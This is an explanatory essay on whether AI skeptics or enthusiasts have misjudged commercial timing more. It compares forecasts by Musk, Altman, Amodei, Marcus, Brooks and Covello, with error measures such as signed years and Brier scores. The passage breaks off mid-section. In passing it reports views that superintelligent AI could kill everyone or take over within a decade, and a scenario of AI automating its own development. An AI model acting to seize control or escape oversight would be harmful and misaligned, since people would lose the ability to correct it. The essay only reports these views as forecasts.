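# Have AI skeptics or AI enthusiasts been more wrong about commercial timing?

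## The two camps, the kinds of forecast, and how an error is measured

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are as old as the field. For most of its history they concerned science, such as when a machine would play championship chess or match a human mind. Since about 2015, many of the best-known ones have concerned business. Forecasters have predicted when driverless taxis would carry paying passengers, how much AI companies would earn, and when software would start to replace office workers. Many of the predicted dates had passed by December 2026, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened. People who expected AI products soon and people who expected them late both tend to think that events have proved them right. They disagree partly about the facts, but a surprising amount of the disagreement is about how to count a forecast's errors.

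### Who counts as a skeptic or an enthusiast

Skeptics in this dispute are forecasters who expected AI products to arrive later, or to earn and change less, than the industry was claiming at the time. Enthusiasts expected them to arrive sooner, or to earn and change more, than most observers did. Critics call enthusiasts "boosters".

The skeptics who come up most often are:

- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, who co-founded companies that make cleaning robots and warehouse robots.
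- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who publishes yearly predictions, many of them about what AI will fail to do.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to take decades over it.

On the other side are:

- Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, who has repeatedly named near dates for self-driving cars.
- Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude.
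- Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

Sorting these people by whether they welcome AI would put several in the wrong camp. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) note in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Altman, Amodei and Musk now back calls to slow AI down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods, is on the enthusiasts' side on timing. Its introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the same mixture of short timelines and worry in a survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines that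 do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite case. They see great potential benefits in AI and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change, which makes them skeptics about commercial timing. They note that some of the industry's strongest critics agree with the industry about what superintelligence would do.

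The label also has to come from what a person forecast at the time, because classifying by outcome would turn Brooks, one of the best-known skeptics, into an enthusiast. Brooks made a list of dated predictions in January 2018 that many readers thought very pessimistic. Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged them to have been a little too optimistic overall.

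Not everyone stays in one camp. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has included predictions of both kinds that missed. One was an enthusiast's forecast that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, and another was a skeptic's forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

### What "commercial" can mean

Much of the argument over whether AI has "arrived" comes from people talking about different stages of arrival. There are four worth keeping apart.

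The first stage is a working demonstration, in which a machine does the job under conditions its makers choose. The second is a service that strangers can buy and use. The third is large scale, when the service reaches a substantial part of its possible market. The last is an economy-wide effect, large enough to show up in employment, output or productivity figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw the lines a little differently in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate inventing methods, building products, and the decision by people and firms to adopt them, and argue that each moves at its own speed. Narayanan gives an example for each step in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals build simple apps with AI, and the final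 step, adaptation, might bring extreme personalization of software.

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) gives rough durations for the stages a technology goes through. New research takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to scale up, and hardware needs longer. Technologies that reshaped the world economy did so after more than fifty years of large-scale use. Driverless cars are the main example. Brooks attended a talk in 1987 that showed one on a freeway near Munich, rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo cars in 2012, and took a Waymo taxi in San Francisco in August 2026, when the company had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in the city. The cars had passed the first two stages by then, but Brooks still calls the scale tiny compared with the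 number of cars in the city.

These durations are an interpretation of how past technologies developed, and they may not apply to generative AI. When a reader suggested that generative AI might compress a fifty-year process into ten years, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every earlier example. That reply is too quick, because AI software runs on machines and networks that already exist, and Epoch AI estimates that the combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew almost fivefold during 2025. Revenue shows that customers are buying, but not that AI has reached the fourth stage.

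A careful forecaster gives each stage its own date. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, Brooks gave 2026 as the earliest year for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. An announcement that "home robots are here" could be true of a laboratory demonstration nine years before it is true of an affordable product.

Profit is a separate question from all four stages. A company can carry large numbers of passengers and lose money on each ride. Brooks expects the profitability of driverless taxis to depend on how often humans have to intervene, a cost that riders barely see. A forecast that a service would be in wide use by some year can therefore be correct even if the service loses money. Nor does a late launch prove that a service will never be profitable.

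### By-date and no-earlier-than forecasts

A by-date forecast is a prediction that something will happen by a stated date. For example, in 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their sources and lists this one among several that show how optimistic the field's first generation was.

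A no-earlier-than forecast is a prediction that something will not happen before a stated date. Cringely (2019), a technology columnist, predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive that year, whatever Musk said. In a list of forecasts for 2026, Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

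Enthusiasts favor by-dates and skeptics favor no-earlier-than dates. People who are building a product or warning about one want to say when it will come, and people who doubt the claim reply that it won't come by then. Brooks's 2018 list, reprinted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), shows the imbalance. Its tables on cars, robotics and AI contain 39 dates. Of these, 28 are no-earlier-than dates, four more are labeled "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050, and six are by-dates.

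Each form can fail in only one direction. A by-date forecast fails if the event comes later or never, but passes if it comes ten years early, however badly the forecast misjudged the pace. A no-earlier-than forecast fails only if the event comes sooner, so it is still right if the event slips by decades or never happens. In 2018, Brooks gave no-earlier-than dates of 2032 and 2036 for people reaching and settling Mars. Brooks now thinks these dates were "wildly optimistic", but expects to mark them "not wrong" in due course because of the form they took.

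Enthusiasts who miss with by-dates will therefore always have been too early, and skeptics who miss with no-earlier-than dates will always have been too late, even if the two camps have identical judgment. No-earlier-than forecasts are also easier to get right. New products usually slip, so a skeptic can say "not before next year" about most of them and collect correct forecasts at very little risk. Comparing the hit rates of the two forms is therefore a poor way to judge who understood the technology better.

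Skeptics sometimes name a by-date, usually for a disappointment. Three of Brooks's six by-dates were for the years in which academics, the technical press and the popular press would start to dwell on the limits of deep learning, the neural-network method behind most current AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted Brooks warning that an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Forecasts of a bust can be too early, just as forecasts of a product can, but this warning was hedged and had no date, so nobody can strictly grade it.

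### Measuring a miss

A forecast can be wrong by two months or by thirty years. Signed error is the size and direction of a miss.

The error in a forecast of a date is the number of years by which it was early or late. Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the forecast was thirty years too early.

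For quantities such as revenue, the natural measure is the ratio of the actual figure to the forecast. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast, 2 means the actual figure was twice the forecast, and 0.5 means it was half. Forecasts of quantities have a great advantage over forecasts of when a technology will arrive in a particular form, because a number can be too high or too low.

To compare the two kinds of error, it helps to turn a ratio into time. Suppose a quantity multiplies by a factor g every year. After t years it has multiplied by g raised to the power t. To find how long it takes to cover the gap between forecast and reality, set that equal to the ratio and solve for t:

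years of error = ln(actual ÷ forecast) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A positive result means the actual figure was ahead of the forecast, and a negative result means it was behind. If sales double every year and come in at four times the forecast, the error is ln 4 ÷ ln 2, or two years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. A twofold miss is an error of one year for something that doubles yearly, but about fourteen years for something that grows 5% a year. AI revenue forecasts can therefore miss by a large ratio but a short time. Respondents in Epoch AI's survey guessed barely half of the actual figure, an error of about five months. The formula assumes steady growth and doesn't work for something that isn't growing.

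*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) uses a related measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how fast the world was moving through their scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. For the numerical predictions, they got about 0.65 by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the choice of average determines how much weight those seven get. Any single number for how wrong a forecaster was depends on a similar choice.

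When forecasters state probabilities, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.81 if the event doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Someone who says 90% ten times and is right nine times averages 0.09, so confident forecasters do well when their confidence is justified.

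In a survey, Epoch AI asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

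One drawback of the Brier score for this subject is that few public forecasts come with a probability. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past long-range forecasts seldom included one, and that many were too vague to grade at all. Musk's dates for self-driving cars and most of Brooks's dates were given without probabilities, and it would be unfair to score them as if the speaker had meant 100%.

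The second is that betting against change scores well for long stretches. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of striking each year, so that it takes fifty years on average to occur. A forecaster who says 0% every year scores better through 49 quiet years than one who says 2%. If the catastrophe strikes in the fiftieth year, their totals are about 1.00 and 0.98 (lower is better), so the forecaster who denied the danger ends up barely behind. Skeptics who answer "not this year" about some large AI breakthrough could be in that position, and a good score so far would not show whether they are.

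### When to grade

Some forecasts are still open, since a by-2030 forecast cannot fail until 2030 is over and a no-earlier-than-2030 forecast cannot succeed until 2030 begins. In July 2026 Brooks marked as correct a forecast that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, because Waymo would have to grow about fivefold in 2027. That is probably right. But treating "it hasn't happened yet" as a verdict favors skeptics, since every no-earlier-than forecast looks good until its date and every by-date forecast looks unfulfilled until the event occurs.

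The opposite shortcut, counting only forecasts that settle before their dates, favors enthusiasts. Before its date, a by-date forecast can only be proved right, and a no-earlier-than forecast can only be proved wrong. These early results are final, but a tally of them alone would contain only enthusiasts' successes and skeptics' failures. The State of AI Report sensibly keeps its nine open forecasts separate from the 69 it has graded.

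The remaining kind of forecast is one whose event happened, but after the predicted date. The report's forecast of a $1 billion training run is an example. It was a miss after a year and was later, in the report's words, "overtaken by events". The report's review of its own misses attributes them to "Timing, more than direction". Williams (2026) makes the same distinction on a larger scale in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, arguing that the strongest objections to people who expect superintelligence soon concern speed and scale, not direction.

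A fair rule grades a dated forecast as a hit or a miss at its date, and separately records the direction and size of any miss and whether the event eventually happened. If a late arrival counted as a hit, a forecast that something would happen by a given date could never be scored as wrong. But a forecast that was one year off would look the same as a forecast of something that never happened if only the date counted. The separate record matters just as much for no-earlier-than forecasts, because it identifies skeptics who correctly said "not before 2021" about an event that still shows no sign of happening.

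The grade also has to rest on the forecaster's own words, which can be hard to establish. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and the quotation became a standard example of AI hype. Minsky denied having said it. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs.

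## The case that enthusiasts have been more wrong

Critics object to enthusiasts' conduct as much as to their accuracy. They describe executives who repeatedly name a near date for a breakthrough, miss it, and name another date about a year later, collecting money and attention the whole time. Brooks writes that "hype-notists manipulate capital markets through their promises", and that people without a technical background confuse ongoing research with the hype about what it will change.

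At the start of 2025, Marcus also criticized OpenAI for previewing products too early, and he expected it to keep doing so "months and perhaps years before they are solid". OpenAI had shown its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 and released it, with restrictions, in December. An AI tutor it demonstrated in May 2024 was still not generally available. On this view, companies present a working demonstration, the first of the four stages of arrival, as if customers could already buy the service.

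The same critics cite promises about driverless cars and a 2016 forecast about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. But they now rely mostly on newer claims by Musk, Altman and Amodei about general intelligence, office work and code.

### Musk on AI smarter than any human

On April 8, 2024, Musk gave a live interview to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Asked about AGI, he defined it as AI smarter than the smartest human and said it would arrive "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024). The first deadline passed at the end of 2025 and the second in April 2026.

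Marcus directly contradicted the first forecast, predicting with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025. A year later he wrote that it had not.

Musk's prediction is a little harder to grade in December 2026, because he attached no test to the word "smarter". On some well-defined work, AI had clearly passed skilled people by then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard exercise in which a model must make a small AI training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. The same document reports large remaining gaps in judgment, such as choosing which goals are worth pursuing. Musk compared AI with any human and didn't limit his claim to certain kinds of work, so on a plain reading it has missed by at least eleven months.

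Musk's predicted date for superintelligence has moved in both directions. In 2023 he put it five or six years away, in 2028 or 2029, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than 'Any Human'*. The 2024 interview brought it several years closer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of that year and would exist by the end of 2027. The two interviews were 21 months apart, but both put the event one to two years away. This is the best example of the cycle that critics describe, and a forecast that never gets closer gives listeners very little information about timing.

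### Altman on agents joining the workforce

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" that year. Critics tend to leave out that he wrote "may", and strictly, a statement that something may happen can't be wrong.

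Altman's colleagues were less careful. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, notes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, soon said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport treats the whole campaign as a failed prediction, and Marcus agrees that agents were not reliable that year.

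AI agents had joined the software workforce by mid-2026 at the latest, about six months after Altman's date. Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. According to JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools and surveys developers, only 3% of professional developers used OpenAI's agent, Codex, in January 2026, but 16% did by May to July. By then, 39% used Claude Code. Marcus's forecast for 2025 made an exception for "very narrow use cases", which could include programming, although it is a large industry.

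The second half of Altman's sentence, about the output of companies, is harder to satisfy. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tested something close to it using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes over the same period at firms that had just adopted them and firms that had not.

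Simple coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software firms produced or the number of people they employed. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a second programmer checks each change before it is added to the software. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. So in August 2026, seven months after Altman's deadline, agents had changed how programmers worked more than they had changed what their companies produced.

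Altman also said, in an interview that VentureBeat (2025) quoted, that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029, so that forecast is still open.

### Amodei on AI writing 90% of code

Amodei's forecast is the easiest of the three to check because it has a number and a short deadline. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that in three to six months the world would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline was September 2025 at the latest, and the second was March 2026. He also expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do and how it should be designed, and to become more productive for a while.

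Even sympathetic accounts have changed the forecast's original wording. Fortune (2026) judged it largely true at Anthropic and false elsewhere, but gave the window as six to nine months, which adds three months to the deadline.

Amodei did not specify whether he meant code at Anthropic, at a handful of leading AI companies, or in programming generally. The last is the more natural sense of "the code" in a talk about jobs.

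The most careful check of the narrow reading is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which the AI safety nonprofit published a little over seven months after the forecast. Amodei had just told the head of another software company that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said when pressed that it held "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged code, meaning the lines that programmers accept into the company's shared codebase. If one-off scripts also counted, the share was probably closer to 90%. Redwood Research thought most people would take the forecast to mean merged code, so it concluded that the forecast had failed.

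Later figures allow a rough estimate of how far off the forecast's timing was. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company calls this a conservative count, partly because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by people. Redwood Research had expected the 90% mark to take nine to fifteen months from the forecast, and Anthropic's figure fits the later part of that range. The forecast would then have missed by three to nine months.

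EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 50% of Google's new code in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the results. So when Amodei's deadline passed, AI was writing about half of the new code at two of the leading developers.

Individual programmers reached that point sooner. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Such statements came from the people most likely to use the tools heavily, so they are a poor guide to an entire company.

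On the broad reading, the forecast was much further off. In January 2026, Fortune estimated that AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they said that agents fully wrote about 47% of their code, and that they wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% without any. Respondents chose from ranges, so the averages add up to 112%, and rescaling them lowers the agents' share to about 42%. Only about 22% of developers let agents write more than four-fifths of their code.

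These are people's own estimates, but data from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, support the same conclusion. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of pull requests, or proposed code changes, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A year after Amodei's deadline, the industry was roughly halfway to 90%.

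| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | AI was ahead on some defined tasks, behind on judgment in mid-2026 | At least 11 months |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Widespread in programming by mid-2026 | Up to about 6 months |
| Altman: agents may materially change company output | End of 2025 | Partial effect on software output by August 2026 | At least 7 months |
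| Amodei: 90% of code, at Anthropic | September 2025 | Over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | About 3 to 9 months |
| Amodei: 90% of code, everywhere | September 2025 | Under half in mid-2026 | More than 12 months |

### Humanoid robots and Watson

Critics have a stronger case on machines that work in the physical world. In July 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025, and hopefully in high production for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he told investors to expect several thousand of the robots, called Optimus, that year. A year later he told them that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

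Marcus predicted at about that time that Optimus and its rival from the startup Figure would be "all demo and very little product" during 2026. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had said in early 2025 that the company could ship 100,000 robots over four years, a target that runs until 2029. Brooks cites a more ambitious target, from another humanoid company's chief executive, of robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. A company Brooks co-founded took more than twenty years to put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and those are small, simple machines.

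Brooks gives detailed reasons to expect such dates to slip. As of January 2026, the robots in company videos mostly gripped things slowly, between two fingers. When companies demonstrated them in person, a human operator controlled the hands remotely. Batteries lasted minutes, and a robot that fell over needed a person to pick it up.

Safety rules are another obstacle. An industrial robot must have a stop button that cuts power to its motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed it. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but these are too weak to help an elderly person out of bed, one of the main jobs companies propose for them.

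In the summer of 2026 Brooks still saw "plenty of humanoid theater", staged in mock homes with wide, clear walkways and no people around. This is evidence about household robots, but Tesla's first targets were for factories, where floors are flat and tasks repeat. Brooks had also been too hopeful about robots in 2018, when he wrongly assumed that aging populations in rich countries would push governments to fund basic research on elder-care robots.

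IBM's Watson, the older case, was a question-answering system that won the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Within days, IBM and the speech-software company Nuance said they expected to sell their first medical products based on it in 18 to 24 months. IBM kept roughly to that schedule, announcing commercial products in February 2013 with the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center in New York.

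Watson failed after its launch. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system for advising cancer doctors and then shelved it. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health division's data and analytics business to an investment firm. A forecaster who tracked only the launch date would have scored Watson as a success. But Watson never reached the third stage, large-scale use, so there is no arrival date from which to measure the error in years.

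### The argument from commercial incentive

Those who think enthusiasts have been more wrong also argue that executives gain from naming early dates whether or not they meet them, so their forecasts will tend to be too early. Missed dates alone don't show that anyone was trying to mislead. Redwood Research argues that Amodei had an interest in implying both that his forecast had come true and that AI progress was fast. It objected less to the forecast than to his failure to admit plainly that it had missed.

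Investors' behavior gives the incentive argument some support. Marcus had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, and he conceded being "flat out wrong about investors" when it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion. Product delays in 2024 evidently did not deter investors. The incentive argument predicts this, but investors would have acted the same way if they thought the delays were short and the products valuable.

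A better test is to compare executives with forecasters who share their general outlook but have nothing to sell. Redwood Research's post allows one such comparison. Its author took AI's power seriously, and saw a 20% chance that AI systems would take over the world within ten years. Yet the author correctly expected Amodei's 90% forecast to fail, and that is the only one of these forecasts whose deadline has passed. The author also expected the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company around the start of 2032, while in early 2026 Amodei expected AI to handle coding from end to end within one or two years.

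Other evidence weakens the argument. Kokotajlo's group sells no AI product, but its scenario for 2025 also predicted developments earlier than they happened, so people without a financial stake can be too early as well. Some people who sell robots are also cautious about timing. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which several founders of humanoid robot companies tried to calm expectations. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, said that the machines were "not yet well defined products". Musk is the least cautious member of the robotics industry, so his predictions don't represent it well.

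Skeptics have interests too. Marcus writes a newsletter with more than 50,000 subscribers, and Brooks runs a company whose mobile robots compete with humanoids for some warehouse work. These interests don't make their forecasts wrong, just as Amodei's don't make his wrong. They are a reason to look up the original statements and check them, which is possible for these claims.

### How enthusiasts answer

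Amodei replied to the critics early in 2026, in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said of the code forecast, "That happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. But he also called the share of lines that AI writes "a very weak criterion". Patel had pointed out that compilers, which translate human-readable code into machine instructions, already write all the code that computers run, and nobody thinks compilers replaced programmers.

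Amodei agreed, and laid out a series of harder tests. The next test after 90% of the lines is 100% of them, followed by 90% of everything a software engineer does, including testing and setting up systems, and then all of it. A 90% fall in demand for engineers would come later still. Amodei said that critics had mistaken the first claim for the last.

Some of them surely did, since the 2025 transcript describes programmers keeping their jobs and becoming more productive. But if the share of lines is a weak measure, then reaching 90% a few months late is weak evidence that AI has transformed programming. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Anthropic's own staff later gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research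 teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

The enthusiasts' better defense is that their software predictions missed by only a short time. When Amodei spoke in March 2025, AI had only recently been writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. It wrote about half seven months later and over 80% after fourteen. Although his forecast of "90% by September" was wrong, it was far more useful to a software company than advice to plan for no change would have been. Redwood Research reads Amodei's words as giving roughly a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42, which is poor but only about half as bad as the score for a 90% forecast.

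Some enthusiasts fit the pattern of missing a date and then moving it much better than others. Musk has done this with both AGI and Optimus. Amodei has changed his measure of AI coding from lines of code to whole tasks, which makes his record harder to follow, but he has not clearly moved his main date. In March 2025 he was 70% to 80% confident that models as capable as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. In early 2026 they were, in Patel's summary, still "just a few years away".

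Redwood Research criticized Amodei but praised him for making a forecast that others could check, and worried that its post would discourage executives from making more. That concern is reasonable, because a list of missed deadlines includes only people who gave deadlines and leaves out executives who say that AI will change everything "soon."

Nobody can grade the boldest claims yet. Amodei's window for Nobel-level models runs from March 2027 to March 2029, and the forecast of end-to-end coding is for between early 2027 and early 2028. Musk's latest date for AI smarter than any human is the end of 2027. If all of these forecasts are off by several years, they will be much larger errors than those in the table above. If they are late by six months, most businesses and governments that planned for the stated dates will have been better prepared than those that ignored them.

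## The case that skeptics have been more wrong

People who hold this view usually accept that executives missed their dates, but they argue that leading skeptics got the direction wrong. Between 2022 and 2026 those skeptics expected AI models to stop improving, customers to lose interest and investors' money to run out. Instead the models improved a great deal, and their users and sales multiplied. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu offers the rule of thumb that if something is already happening, the people who say it can never happen are probably wrong.

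The forecasts vary a lot in quality. Some were hedged essays with no date, and others were flat predictions that the boom would end by a particular quarter.

### Marcus on a wall and a dud

The best-known forecast of a technical stall is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had reported that language models improve in a regular way as developers train them on more data. AI companies were starting to spend heavily on the expectation that these patterns, called scaling laws, would continue.

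Marcus replied that scaling laws are only observations, like the long improvement in computer chips, and that such trends can end. Scaling laws also measured how well a model predicts words, which he thought had little to do with understanding them. Recent research on models larger than GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had found weaker gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

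The essay is more careful than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that diminishing returns were "perhaps" close. He gave no date, so nobody can score the claim as right or wrong. But it was a poor guide to the next few years. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was clearly better, and by 2026 systems built on deep learning were writing most of the code at some of the companies that make them.

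The argument has held up better on the limits of making models larger. In late 2024 several industry insiders said that training ever larger models on ever more text was bringing smaller gains, and Marcus counts this as confirmation. But developers had already found another way to improve their models. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering, began to appear in the same months, and they are neural networks too. Foreseeing the smaller gains would have helped a business only if no other method had taken over.

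Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Much of it is about that, and nobody has refuted the claim. But a reader in 2022 who took the title at face value and decided to wait before investing in AI would have made a costly mistake. Marcus reviewed the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and wrote that he would raise the same concerns again.

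In August 2023, Marcus wrote in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* that generative AI revenue "isn't there yet, and might never come". Investors were valuing AI companies as if they would serve trillion-dollar markets, while the industry's actual revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. He acknowledged that revenue could grow a thousandfold but called that "mighty speculative".

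Although the title is a question, Marcus treated it as a prediction. Eleven days later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, he called it his bet that ChatGPT would turn out to be a dud, and added that "it's not obvious I am wrong". He cited an S&P Global survey in which 28% of respondents had an AI project running across their whole company, while 31% had got no further than pilots.

That was a reasonable view in August 2023, but it turned out to be wrong. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take in $68 billion a year, 75 to 340 times what Marcus thought the entire industry was earning. No single company's revenue has grown a thousandfold, but far less growth was enough to disprove the claim that the revenue might never come.

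### Covello on the trillion-dollar question

Jim Covello, head of stock research at the bank Goldman Sachs, made a narrower argument in the bank's June 2024 report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* He expected companies to spend about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure over the following years and asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. Online shopping had been cheap from the start and had undercut expensive shops. AI was starting out expensive, and many people hoped to use it to replace low-paid work. Covello's own team had found that AI could update the figures in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. (The same report interviewed the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected only small gains in growth.)

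Covello put a time limit on only one part of his argument, guessing that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses for AI did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025. He also warned that bubbles can last a long time and advised clients to keep their shares in the companies supplying the construction boom. Clients who followed that advice did well for more than two years.

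Important uses did become clearer by Covello's deadline, mainly in programming, so his condition for fading enthusiasm was never met. He was most wrong in thinking that the technology was not designed to solve complex problems. Luu describes using AI agents to build a new regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns, with only minutes of human time, and estimates that hiring people who could do this would once have cost at least a million dollars. Covello's question about returns is still open, because most of the money has yet to be spent or earned back.

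At the end of 2024, many people thought the skeptics were winning. In *Looking Back at 2024*, the technology writer John Battelle (2024) gave himself a good grade for predicting that "the AI party takes a pause". He cited a July Washington Post headline about Wall Street seeing a bubble and a December Wall Street Journal headline about the next big advance being late and "crazy expensive". In *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, published in August as technology shares fell, the reporter Sharon Goldman (2024) described the end of an infatuation. Battelle's grade was fair on the evidence of that December, but the same forecast would have earned a much worse one a year later. Anyone who relied on headlines would have mistaken a slow year for a turning point.

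### Luu's audit of Zitron

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, has made more of these forecasts than Marcus or Covello, and made them more bluntly. Luu, who calls Zitron the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen, reviewed his record in 2026.

Luu got the idea from a Reddit post attacking Zitron's predictions on a forum for people who want AI to advance quickly. Since the poster might have picked the worst cases, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped items ChatGPT had misread, along with predictions that had not come due, could not be proved wrong, or were true almost by definition.

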